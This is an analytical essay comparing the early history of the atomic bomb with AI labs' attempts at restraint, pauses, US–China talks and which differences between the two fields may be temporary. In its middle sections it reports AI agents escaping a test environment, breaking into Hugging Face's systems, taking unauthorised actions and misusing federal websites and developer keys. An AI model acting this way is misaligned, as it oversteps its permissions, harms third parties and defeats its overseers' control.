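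On 22 April the French published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. This number mattered because a chain reaction continues only if, on average, at least one neutron from each fission causes another:

*neutrons per fission × share that cause another fission ≥ 1*

The Columbia group estimated that each fission releases two neutrons, which means half of them would have to cause another fission to sustain a chain reaction. The French paper's estimate of 3.5 lowered that share to 29 per cent. The true number is about 2.5, which requires 40 per cent, so the French paper made a chain reaction look easier than it was. The paper prompted officially supported research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

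### Censorship by post

Szilard had more success in 1940. In February he withheld a paper of his own on reactor design. Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, then found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that graphite could be used to slow the neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, decided in Szilard's favour. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to hold back a paper that predicted the element now called plutonium and, without his realising it, described the easiest route to a bomb.

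In June two physicists at Berkeley published the discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium. They had not seen the connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin began asking journal editors, on his own initiative, to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within a few weeks, his committee controlled what American journals published on fission.

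The government took no part in this self-censorship, which an admiral had suggested at a meeting of its uranium committee. Breit probably succeeded where Szilard had failed because German troops were overrunning France, but he also offered physicists better terms. His committee expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the physicists' public spirit, while Szilard had suggested extra pay for young scientists who gave up a publication.

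Two studies of these efforts, both written partly to look for lessons for AI, differ on how much secrecy mattered. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises a case study of Szilard by Katja Grace, who later led the large survey of AI researchers. Grace concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German project, but that this may have made little difference because the Germans were far behind for unrelated reasons. According to the summary, his secrecy campaign largely ended when Joliot-Curie refused to cooperate. That is hard to reconcile with Weart's account, in which physicists withheld the most valuable results, on graphite and plutonium, a year later.

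Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, gives Szilard more credit for those later results. German scientists measured carbon wrongly and abandoned it, so they depended on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. But Ord also emphasizes how often secrecy failed or backfired. Soviet physicists published an accurate figure for graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans apparently did not notice, so Fermi's paper might not have helped them either. Soviet scientists guessed that America was working on a bomb because well-known names had disappeared from its journals. Soviet spies then collected thousands of pages of American and British secrets.

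Ord thinks the Berkeley neptunium paper also went unnoticed by the countries that would have gained most from it. That may be too generous, because he dates German physicists' idea of a plutonium bomb to July 1940, within weeks of the paper. They could have reached the idea independently, though.

On this evidence, secrecy worked against Germany, which made little effort to find out what the Americans knew, but failed against the Soviet Union, which tried hard. Ord expects AI to be more like the Soviet case. He estimates that even an AI lab as secure as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas to rivals within two months to two years.

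### After the German threat

Most of the physicists in the British and American programmes joined because they feared a German bomb. Germany decided against a crash programme in 1942, but the Allies learned this only late in the war. Einstein, who had signed Szilard's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the bomb, said afterwards he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail.

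Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, acted on that reasoning. In late 1944 he concluded that Germany had no serious bomb project and asked to leave. Historians know of no other scientist who quit the project for reasons of conscience. Security officers suspected Rotblat of spying, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. His departure therefore influenced nobody at the time and did not delay the bomb.

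Niels Bohr hoped to avoid an arms race by telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it. Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt, but Churchill then blocked the idea. Roosevelt cannot have been firmly convinced, since in September 1944 he and Churchill agreed in writing to keep the bomb secret and make enquiries about Bohr. Ord points out that the plan would have done little harm, because the Soviet Union already had many of the secrets.

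In June 1945 a committee of seven at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the committee warned that the American monopoly would not last, that secrecy would give no protection, and that having more bombs than a rival would not prevent a sudden attack. The monopoly ended four years later, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. Four physicists advising the government, including Enrico Fermi, also considered a demonstration but reluctantly concluded that none would persuade Japan to surrender.

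Szilard then organised a petition. His first version opposed any use of the bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum, but the final one asked only that Japan first learn the terms of surrender and have a chance to accept them. Szilard and 69 others signed it on 17 July. Ord cites an estimate that 6,000 to 10,000 scientists worked on the project, so roughly 1 per cent signed. More might have signed if they had been free to, since the petition spread quickly at Oak Ridge until the military stopped it, arguing that it revealed that a usable bomb existed. The petition never reached President Truman. Ord blames James Byrnes, the secretary of state, while others blame Groves, who held it back until August.

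Scientists had a more official way to object in 1949. That October, two months after the first Soviet test, eight scientists and engineers advised the Atomic Energy Commission against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, chaired the group. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", though their opposition depended on other countries pledging not to build it. Teller and others lobbied for it, and the commission was divided. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that the work would continue, after his advisers told him the Soviet Union could build one too. Fermi was helping with calculations for the bomb by that summer.

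### From GPT-2 to Mythos

The first well-known case of restraint in AI was OpenAI's release of GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible paragraphs. In February 2019 the company decided, without any outside request, to publish only a small version, citing the risk of fake news and spam. Two students at Brown University trained their own copy of the full model with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing and released it in August. OpenAI published the original in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave researchers time to study how to detect machine-written text, but it also convinced many people in the field that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to attract attention.

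After that, researchers and executives mostly tried to restrain each other, or to get governments to do it, through open letters:

| Date | Who asked | For what | Who complied | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Researchers and executives, including Elon Musk | A pause of at least six months in training models stronger than GPT-4 | No leading lab | Wide public debate; Musk announced his own AI company in July |
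| May 2023 | Researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | That the world give extinction risk from AI the priority it gives pandemics and nuclear war | The statement made no specific request | Britain held the first international summit on AI safety in November |
| June 2024 | 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | A right to warn the public without retaliation | OpenAI had just dropped a threat to the shares of departing critics | A Californian law of 2025 protects whistleblowers at frontier labs |
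| October 2025 | Researchers, politicians and celebrities | A ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it | No leading lab | In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders pushed to outlaw the most advanced AI |

The 2024 letter asked for the least and has the clearest result, since a government could protect whistleblowers without slowing any company down.

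Labs also made promises. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy under which it would pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar frameworks. But these promises restrain a company only while they are easy to keep, because it can relax or withdraw them when rivals catch up. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic has since removed its pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

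The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 had a better basis than the GPT-2 decision, because the model could already find serious security flaws. Anthropic limited the release so that defenders could repair software before attackers had a similar tool. Open-weight models trail by about four to seven months in cyber abilities, so the head start probably lasts about that long. Anthropic also gave up fairly little, since it could still use the model and give selected partners access to it, whereas Joliot-Curie would have risked both his priority and his funding by withholding his results.

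### The pauses of 2026

The labs gave up more that summer. In July two of OpenAI's test models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI halted development for a time. On 29 July more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs, including OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders, published a letter to the American government. ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that they asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They wanted the option of slowing down but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea.

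At the end of August, Anthropic paused some of its training after its agents had also taken unauthorised actions. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) notes that the company had earlier said it would not need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed.

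On 7 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on training research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and said that neither company was acting responsibly. Others had left labs with similar warnings, but this time two senior colleagues who were staying at Anthropic agreed publicly with much of what he said. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, said that employees' concern increased with seniority.

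Five days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to pace its development. Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the idea within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, recounts. Amodei listed possible international agreements in order of difficulty:

1. a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons;
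2. testing of models before release;
3. a speed limit on AI that improves itself;
4. a substantial slowdown of all frontier development, or even a pause.

Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, report that he compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but preserved each side's deterrent. The comparison is weak on an important point, because a country that capped its missiles could still retaliate with the ones it had, while a country that slows its AI research has no comparable guarantee against a rival that cheats.

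On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites, and within hours it paused training its latest models. In one case the agents found developer keys for Department of Education data. In another, without being told to, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, notes that this was the company's second halt in three months. OpenAI said it would resume only with additional safeguards and expected to pause again.

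### Builders who warn and keep building

In both fields, most of the people who warned of the dangers also kept building the technology. Szilard alerted Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb, helped design the first reactor, and then petitioned against using the weapon. OpenAI told reporters in September that it had begun training a far more powerful model on 28 August, between its two pauses. Anthropic and OpenAI have released new flagship models since their leaders called for a slower pace.

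The warnings may still be sincere, as Szilard's were. Marks says companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, which is close to what Frisch said about Germany. The pattern also arises partly because the people best placed to describe a danger, and so to be heard, are usually those who work on it. More of these people have left AI than left the bomb project. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, resigned from Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks.

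The usual story overstates how consistently fear of a rival has defeated restraint. In 1939 the French physicists were as alarmed by Hitler as Szilard's friends were, but they thought a bomb was many years away. They refused to withhold their results partly because other physicists might publish first, much as a company fears a competitor. By 1940 the German threat had made physicists more willing to keep secrets. Withholding results denied them to an enemy without slowing the Americans much, so secrecy and the race to build a bomb supported each other. Refusing to build one, by contrast, would have left Germany without a competitor.

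The same distinction fits AI quite well. Labs now keep most of their training methods secret, which protects their business as well as the public. OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons when it withheld the details of GPT-4 in 2023. Labs have been much slower to accept limits that would let a rival overtake them. Fear of a rival only partly explains the bomb, though, because work on it continued without a break after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

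For AI, the rival is China. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows, since an unpaced Chinese project would otherwise pull ahead. If the leader's speed falls to a share *s* of the rival's, the lead lasts for:

*months until the rival catches up = lead in months ÷ (1 − s)*

Chinese labs lag by seven months on average, so a complete American pause would use up the lead in seven months. Working at half speed would use it up in 14 months, and working at 80 per cent of full speed in 35. The lead would probably last longer than these figures suggest, because they assume that the Chinese labs keep their present speed whatever the Americans do. Some Chinese progress comes from training on the answers of American models, and a slower frontier would give the labs less to copy. Amodei's limit is therefore somewhat looser than it sounds.

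### Who still listens after the money is spent

The physicists lost influence when spending surged. Ord puts the American programme's spending at about $15 million in its first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three. In 1940 Breit could censor a whole field by letter, but in 1945 Szilard could not get a petition to the president, and Byrnes told him that Congress would want to know what it had got for $2 billion. The rules had also changed in 1941, when Roosevelt reserved nuclear policy for a small committee and his science adviser, Vannevar Bush, told the physicists not to discuss it.

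AI companies have committed far more money, and those commitments already limit what they can do. Anthropic has to pay for the compute it has ordered whether or not it trains anything new. During a pause, the company could use the chips to serve customers, but it would eventually lose those customers to labs with better models. The Trump administration is another obstacle to a pause. When a reporter raised the subject in September, the president said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

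Still, AI researchers seem to have kept more influence than the physicists did. They can resign, speak publicly the same day and find work at a rival lab, whereas a weapons scientist in the United States after 1946 had only one possible employer. It is less clear how much AI researchers have achieved with this influence. The labs paused after their models had broken into other people's systems or misused government websites. Before that, no letter or resignation had stopped a training run.

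The scientists also won some arguments. In 1946 physicists helped persuade Congress to put atomic energy under civilian instead of military control. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling presented the United Nations with a petition against nuclear tests that more than 11,000 scientists eventually signed, and in 1963 the superpowers banned all but underground tests. Public alarm about fallout probably mattered more than the signatures. In both cases, the scientists asked for something a government could grant without giving up its weapons.

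### Shares and suspicions

Critics have good reason to ask what people who warn about AI today stand to gain. The Manhattan Project's scientists earned salaries, while many AI researchers own shares in their labs, and in September Anthropic was reportedly aiming for a valuation of up to $2 trillion. David Sacks, a former Trump official, suspected that the call for pacing was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules written to suit the companies they regulate. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few labs in one country would set limits for everyone, protected by a waiver from competition law. Gomez competes with those labs, but his objection is sound, because limits agreed by the leading labs on the pace of development could keep them ahead.

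Self-interest explains some of the warnings much better than others. It fits the chief executives' proposals reasonably well, though a slower pace would also cost them sales. It does not explain why Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, would say shortly before its share sale that the company had no plan for controlling superintelligence, or why Coxon would give up a job at one of the world's most valuable start-ups. Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public this year because it had too much safety work to do. But Nolan had reported three days earlier that the timetable was already slipping towards 2027, so Altman may have given up less than it seemed.

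Sacks proposed a fair test, which was for OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. OpenAI's pause on 25 September partly meets it, but the company had just found its agents misbehaving on government websites and could hardly have carried on as before. A lab slowing down without an embarrassing incident would be better evidence.

Outside scrutiny is another way to keep labs honest. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as employees, including offices, badges and laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution said the arrangement would remain voluntary and company-controlled until the labs settled and published the details. The physicists had no such evaluators, because wartime secrecy prevented outside review even of the calculation that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere.

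### Whether the physicists agreed

Several works in Hatz's review argue that the world lacks the agreement about AI's dangers that it had about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Scientists also lack that agreement if the comparison is with 1945. By then everyone on the Manhattan Project knew roughly what the bomb would do, while AI researchers' views range from Hubinger's to those of Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology.

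In 1939, however, physicists were just as divided. Bohr doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion, and said separating enough uranium-235 would require turning the United States into one huge factory. A French estimate published that May put the uranium needed for a bomb at 13 tons or more. Early in 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Birmingham, calculated that a pound or two of pure uranium-235 would be enough. Their figure was much too low, but they were right that a bomb did not need tons. Within 18 months British experts accepted that a bomb was feasible. The physicists came to agree because they could calculate and measure the quantity in dispute, which AI researchers cannot yet do.

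Even in 1945, scientists agreed only on what the bomb could do. When the Chicago laboratory polled 150 of its scientists that July on how to use it, 15 per cent favoured whatever way was most effective militarily. Another 46 per cent preferred a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, and most of the rest wanted a demonstration without an attack.

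## Sorting temporary differences from lasting ones

Physicists in 1939 were as divided about fission as AI researchers are about AI now. The difference in expert agreement between the two fields therefore depends on which year of nuclear history one picks, and the same may be true of other differences on the critics' list. But a defender of the analogy can dismiss any inconvenient difference by calling it temporary, so we need a test for which differences are temporary.

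### A test for each difference

Three questions can be put to every difference:

1. Did it also hold for nuclear technology in its first decade, from the discovery of fission in December 1938 to the end of 1948?
2. Does it come from policy or from AI's present stage, or does it follow from the nature of software?
3. What observable event would end it?

A difference is temporary if nuclear technology once resembled AI in that respect, people could change it, and someone can name the event that would end it. It is lasting if it follows from what the two technologies are. A few differences fit neither description and are better classified as open.

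The nuclear decade has to start with the discovery of fission, because starting at Hiroshima would leave out the years when physicists worked and published freely. AI has no such obvious starting point. Hiroshima came six years and eight months after the Berlin fission experiment. Counting the same interval from Google's transformer paper of June 2017 gives February 2024, so by that count AI's equivalent of Hiroshima should have come almost three years ago. Counting from the release of ChatGPT gives July 2029. Neither date is a prediction, because AI need not follow the nuclear timetable. The nuclear precedent shows that a difference can end, but showing that one is ending requires evidence about AI itself.

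### Private direction

University physicists largely chose their own fission research until the US Army took charge in 1942, and Congress made government ownership permanent in 1946. The war and the cost of the plants ended the physicists' independence. No university could have paid for Oak Ridge. AI companies can pay for their data centres, so at least one of those causes is missing today.

In 2026 the American government blocked a release for the first time but left training to the labs, so control over releases and control over training should be judged separately. Companies' sole control over releases already looks shaky, and it would end if the government passed a licensing law or forced OpenAI or Google to withdraw a model. Their sole control over training would end if they needed permission for large training runs. Aschenbrenner expected a government project by 2027 or 2028, so the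 end of 2028 is a fair deadline for both changes.

Private companies may well continue to train AI models after that. Governments decide which medicines and airliners can be sold, but they don't develop them, and those industries, like AI, get their revenue from ordinary customers.

### What Washington and Beijing have written down

No treaty restrained nuclear weapons in their first decade. The Baruch Plan failed, the IAEA opened only in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. AI is in a similar position, since no treaty limits what a frontier lab may build. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024, but it deals with human rights and democracy and exempts national security.

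The United States and China have been talking about AI on and off for three years. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the early results modest. Officials met in Geneva in 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reports that, before the first round that month, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the two sides to try to settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

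Xi's state visit that month produced three written sentences on AI, which China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists as the seventh of eight items. They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American version, which is nearly identical but uses "super intelligence" throughout, where the Chinese text uses "AI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use "super intelligence".

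More seriously, as Berkowitz also points out, nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. It is unclear from the September text, for example, whether Washington would have had to call Beijing when OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face in July.

Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The hotline, agreed in June 1963, was a teletype link. The memorandum that created it specified the cable's route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, but not the events that called for a message. The superpowers added those in 1971, when they promised to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. By that standard, the AI channel is at an earlier stage than the hotline was when it was agreed.

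The November meeting produced larger claims but, so far, little more in writing. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

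China's official account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026), quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. It mentions no military agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how such an agreement would work.

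Even a written version would need careful drafting. In his essay for the Modern War Institute, Rehman cites the Stanford researcher Herbert Lin, who complains that phrases such as keeping humans "in the loop" are too vague. They often leave it unclear whether a machine may assess the early-warning data that a human then uses to decide.

Summits alone will not fix this. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow decisions through, leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process". That phrase describes the September text well.

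Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks people overstate the common objection that AI changes too fast for any treaty, because armed forces absorb new technology slowly and an agreement on military use would not go out of date within months. It also thinks commercial development can help negotiators, since companies' testing practices are already partly public and so are easier to cite than those of a secret programme. Both points are sensible for military use, but they don't help much with a cap on training, where the labs set the pace.

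This difference could also shrink if nuclear arms control weakens. Perry World House notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended in May without an agreed document. The IAEA still conducts inspections, but it was more accurate in 1990 than in 2026 to say that nuclear weapons have treaties and AI does not.

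The nearest trigger is a published definition of the AI incidents that the US and Chinese governments must report. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, leaving two more years for summits before the end of 2028. An inspectorate is much further off. The IAEA opened 12 years after Hiroshima, and the same interval after ChatGPT's release would end in late 2034.

### Open publication

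Physicists published freely on fission until 1940, when they began to censor themselves, and in 1946 Congress made weapons data secret by law. Some openness had returned by August 1955, when the nuclear powers released a great deal of reactor science at a United Nations conference in Geneva but kept bomb designs secret.

AI research has become more secretive too, at least at the leading American labs, which publish neither their weights nor most of their methods. But policy has moved toward openness. Rehman notes in an essay for the Modern War Institute that the Trump administration supports open-weight models because it wants the world to adopt American AI rather than Chinese AI. The export rule of November 2026 dropped the licensing category for model weights. Meanwhile, Chinese labs still publish the best open-weight models.

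Whether to publish is a choice, so this difference passes the second question. But one team that publishes can undo everyone else's restraint, as Joliot-Curie's did in 1939. The trigger would therefore have to be both the United States and China requiring a licence to publish the weights of models above some tested level of ability. Neither government seems close to that, and 2030 is probably an optimistic deadline. They also could not copy the compromise of 1955, because a model has no harmless part that could be released on its own.

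### Disagreement about the danger

Horowitz and Kahn argue in AI Frontiers that nuclear controls relied on "a unique global consensus on nuclear dangers", which came from the bomb's destructive use. They are right about the years after 1945, but British experts had already concluded from calculation and measurement by 1941 that a bomb was feasible, four years before the first test.

AI researchers might settle one part of their dispute in a similar way. In the trial with 153 novices, 5 of the 76 people without AI completed the core steps of producing a virus, or 6.6 per cent. That trial was too small to show whether AI makes much difference. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from *p₁* to *p₂*, at the usual 5 per cent level of significance:

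*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

Researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as before, to detect a doubling from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. A trial of that size with current models would be expensive but quite possible by the end of 2028. The result could favour the sceptics, which would narrow the disagreement just as well.

Nobody has proposed a comparable experiment for loss of control. The physicists could argue about critical mass because it was a real physical quantity, but researchers who disagree about loss of control often disagree about what a future system would be like. That question may stay open until someone builds the system.

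Rehman expects people to be slow to recognize superintelligence, for the related reason that a new system would leave nothing like the radioactive debris that revealed the Soviet nuclear test of 1949.

### The missing shock

The difference people most often call temporary is that AI has not caused a public disaster. Nuclear technology had not caused one either until 6 August 1945. But this difference is the absence of an event, so no one can end it by changing a policy, and saying that it will end when a disaster happens doesn't predict that one will.

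The usual story also overstates Hiroshima's effect. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe found that proposals which would normally have looked naive got a serious hearing between 1944 and 1951 because of the bomb's spectacular impact and a sense of crisis. That period began with Bohr's appeals to Roosevelt and Churchill, before the public knew about the bomb, and ended without an agreement.

Smaller or narrower shocks did more. Nobody attacked with a nuclear weapon during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, yet the hotline followed within eight months and a partial test ban within ten. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and five months later governments adopted a convention requiring states to report any nuclear accident that might spread radiation across a border. In both cases, the governments wanted something specific that they could quickly put into an agreement.

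Several AI scares in 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face and the agents on federal websites, led labs to pause training. It is hard to tell whether the scares had anything to do with the incident channel, which the two governments were already discussing.

A shock would have an effect like Chernobyl's only if governments agreed on what had caused it. A reasonable trigger would therefore be the US and Chinese governments publishing compatible accounts of AI's part in the same disaster or near-disaster. There is no good basis for predicting when that would happen, so whether this difference is temporary or lasting remains open.

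### Differences with no nuclear path to closure

People can copy model weights at almost no cost, and a thief who copies them leaves the owner's file intact. The nearest nuclear equivalent is a bomb design, which is useless without fissile material.

AI is valuable because people use it every day, while a nuclear arsenal serves mainly to deter attacks without being used. States can therefore limit their warheads and still deter attacks, but limiting the use of an AI model reduces its owner's revenue every day.

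Civilian and military users can also share one AI model, since the same weights can help a company check its own software or help an army break into someone else's. Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology diverge before the final product, because power stations mostly run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while a weapon normally needs about 90 per cent.

Finally, AI-enabled attacks are harder to trace than missiles, because hackers route their attacks through other people's computers, while satellites can detect where a missile was launched. Anthropic could trace the Chinese campaign of 2025 because the attackers were using its service, but someone running an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with the developer.

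Nuclear history doesn't show how these differences could close. The changes after 1938 were decisions about who owned the technology, who could publish and which agreements states signed, and none of them made warheads possible to copy or created a daily market for them. Changes in AI might narrow the differences, for instance if chips were built to block stolen weights from running, but the evidence for that would have to come from computer security, not nuclear history.

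### Similarities that could fade

The same test applies to the similarities, and several may not last. In the nuclear case, uranium ore was in limited supply for only a few years, and centrifuge halls replaced the huge enrichment plants.

The chip chokepoint is the most exposed. Huawei will make less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia this year, by Epoch AI's estimate. Suppose the chokepoint counts as broken once that figure reaches 25 per cent. To get there by 2030, Huawei would have to raise its output relative to Nvidia's by

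*(25 ÷ 4)^¼ ≈ 1.58*

or 58 per cent a year, four years running. Epoch AI expects the ratio to fall by 2028 if China cannot buy foreign memory, so the chokepoint will probably survive the decade. A working Chinese EUV machine in volume production would be a reason to think again.

Frontier training would become harder to detect if a lab trained a leading model without any site above, say, 100 megawatts, less than a tenth of Abilene's capacity. The number of builders stays small only while the leaders outspend everyone else, and they cannot keep multiplying their spending for many more years. If a lab from a third country stayed within three months of the frontier for a full year, that would be good evidence that the group of builders was widening.

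State involvement could shrink after an election or a court ruling, because no statute sets out the power the government used in June. Scientists' warnings can also fade even when the danger has not. Public alarm about nuclear weapons dropped after the test ban of 1963, although the world's stockpile kept growing until 1986. Catastrophic potential is the similarity least likely to weaken, because more capable models can generally do more harm.

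The order of these changes matters. Controls on fissile material were useful to the treaty system because the material was still scarce when states signed. If the chokepoint in chip supply disappears in 2031 and AI inspections begin only in 2034, AI will have gained institutions more like those for nuclear weapons after losing the scarcity that made those institutions work.

### Whether "temporary" can excuse anything

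A critic could object that this distinction is too convenient, because any mismatch between AI and nuclear weapons can be called temporary and no observation could ever prove otherwise.

The objection is right about much of the debate, and the remedy is to count a claim only if it gives a date or a trigger in advance. President Kennedy's warning that there could be 15 to 25 nuclear states in the 1970s met that standard, so we can tell it was wrong. Aschenbrenner's forecast also meets it, but the claim that "AI is still in its 1945" does not, because it has neither a date nor a trigger.

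Critics, too, have to say when a difference they call temporary will end. The AI Frontiers essay calls the concentration of chipmaking temporary and says that Chinese companies could catch up "in time". Without a date, that claim is no better than a promise from a defender of the analogy that a treaty will come eventually.

The deadlines below are judgements, and others may reasonably choose different ones if they do so beforehand. If a deadline passes without its trigger occurring, the difference should count as lasting until new evidence appears. "Confidence" means how likely the class is to be right.

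| Difference | Class | Trigger that would end it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies alone decide what to release | Temporary | A licensing law, or a forced withdrawal of an OpenAI or Google model, by the end of 2028 | Medium |
| Companies alone decide what to train | Temporary | A lab needs permission to start a large training run, by the end of 2028 | Low |
| No binding US–China rules on AI incidents | Temporary | A published definition of incidents that both must report, by the end of 2028 | Medium |
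| No inspectorate | Temporary | A body with the right to check declared training runs, by the end of 2034 | Low |
| Developers may publish powerful weights | Temporary | Licensing of such releases in both the US and China, by the end of 2030 | Low |
| Disagreement about help with biological weapons | Temporary | A laboratory trial with about 320 people per group, by the end of 2028 | Medium |
| Disagreement about loss of control | Open | No agreed experiment | Low |
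| No shocking public event | Open | Compatible US and Chinese accounts of AI's part in a disaster or near-disaster; no date | Low |
| Weights can be copied | Lasting | None in the nuclear record | High |
| AI earns its value by daily use | Lasting | None in the nuclear record | High |
| Civilian and military uses share one model | Lasting | None in the nuclear record | High |
| AI-enabled attacks are harder to trace | Lasting | None in the nuclear record, though better tracing could narrow it | Medium |
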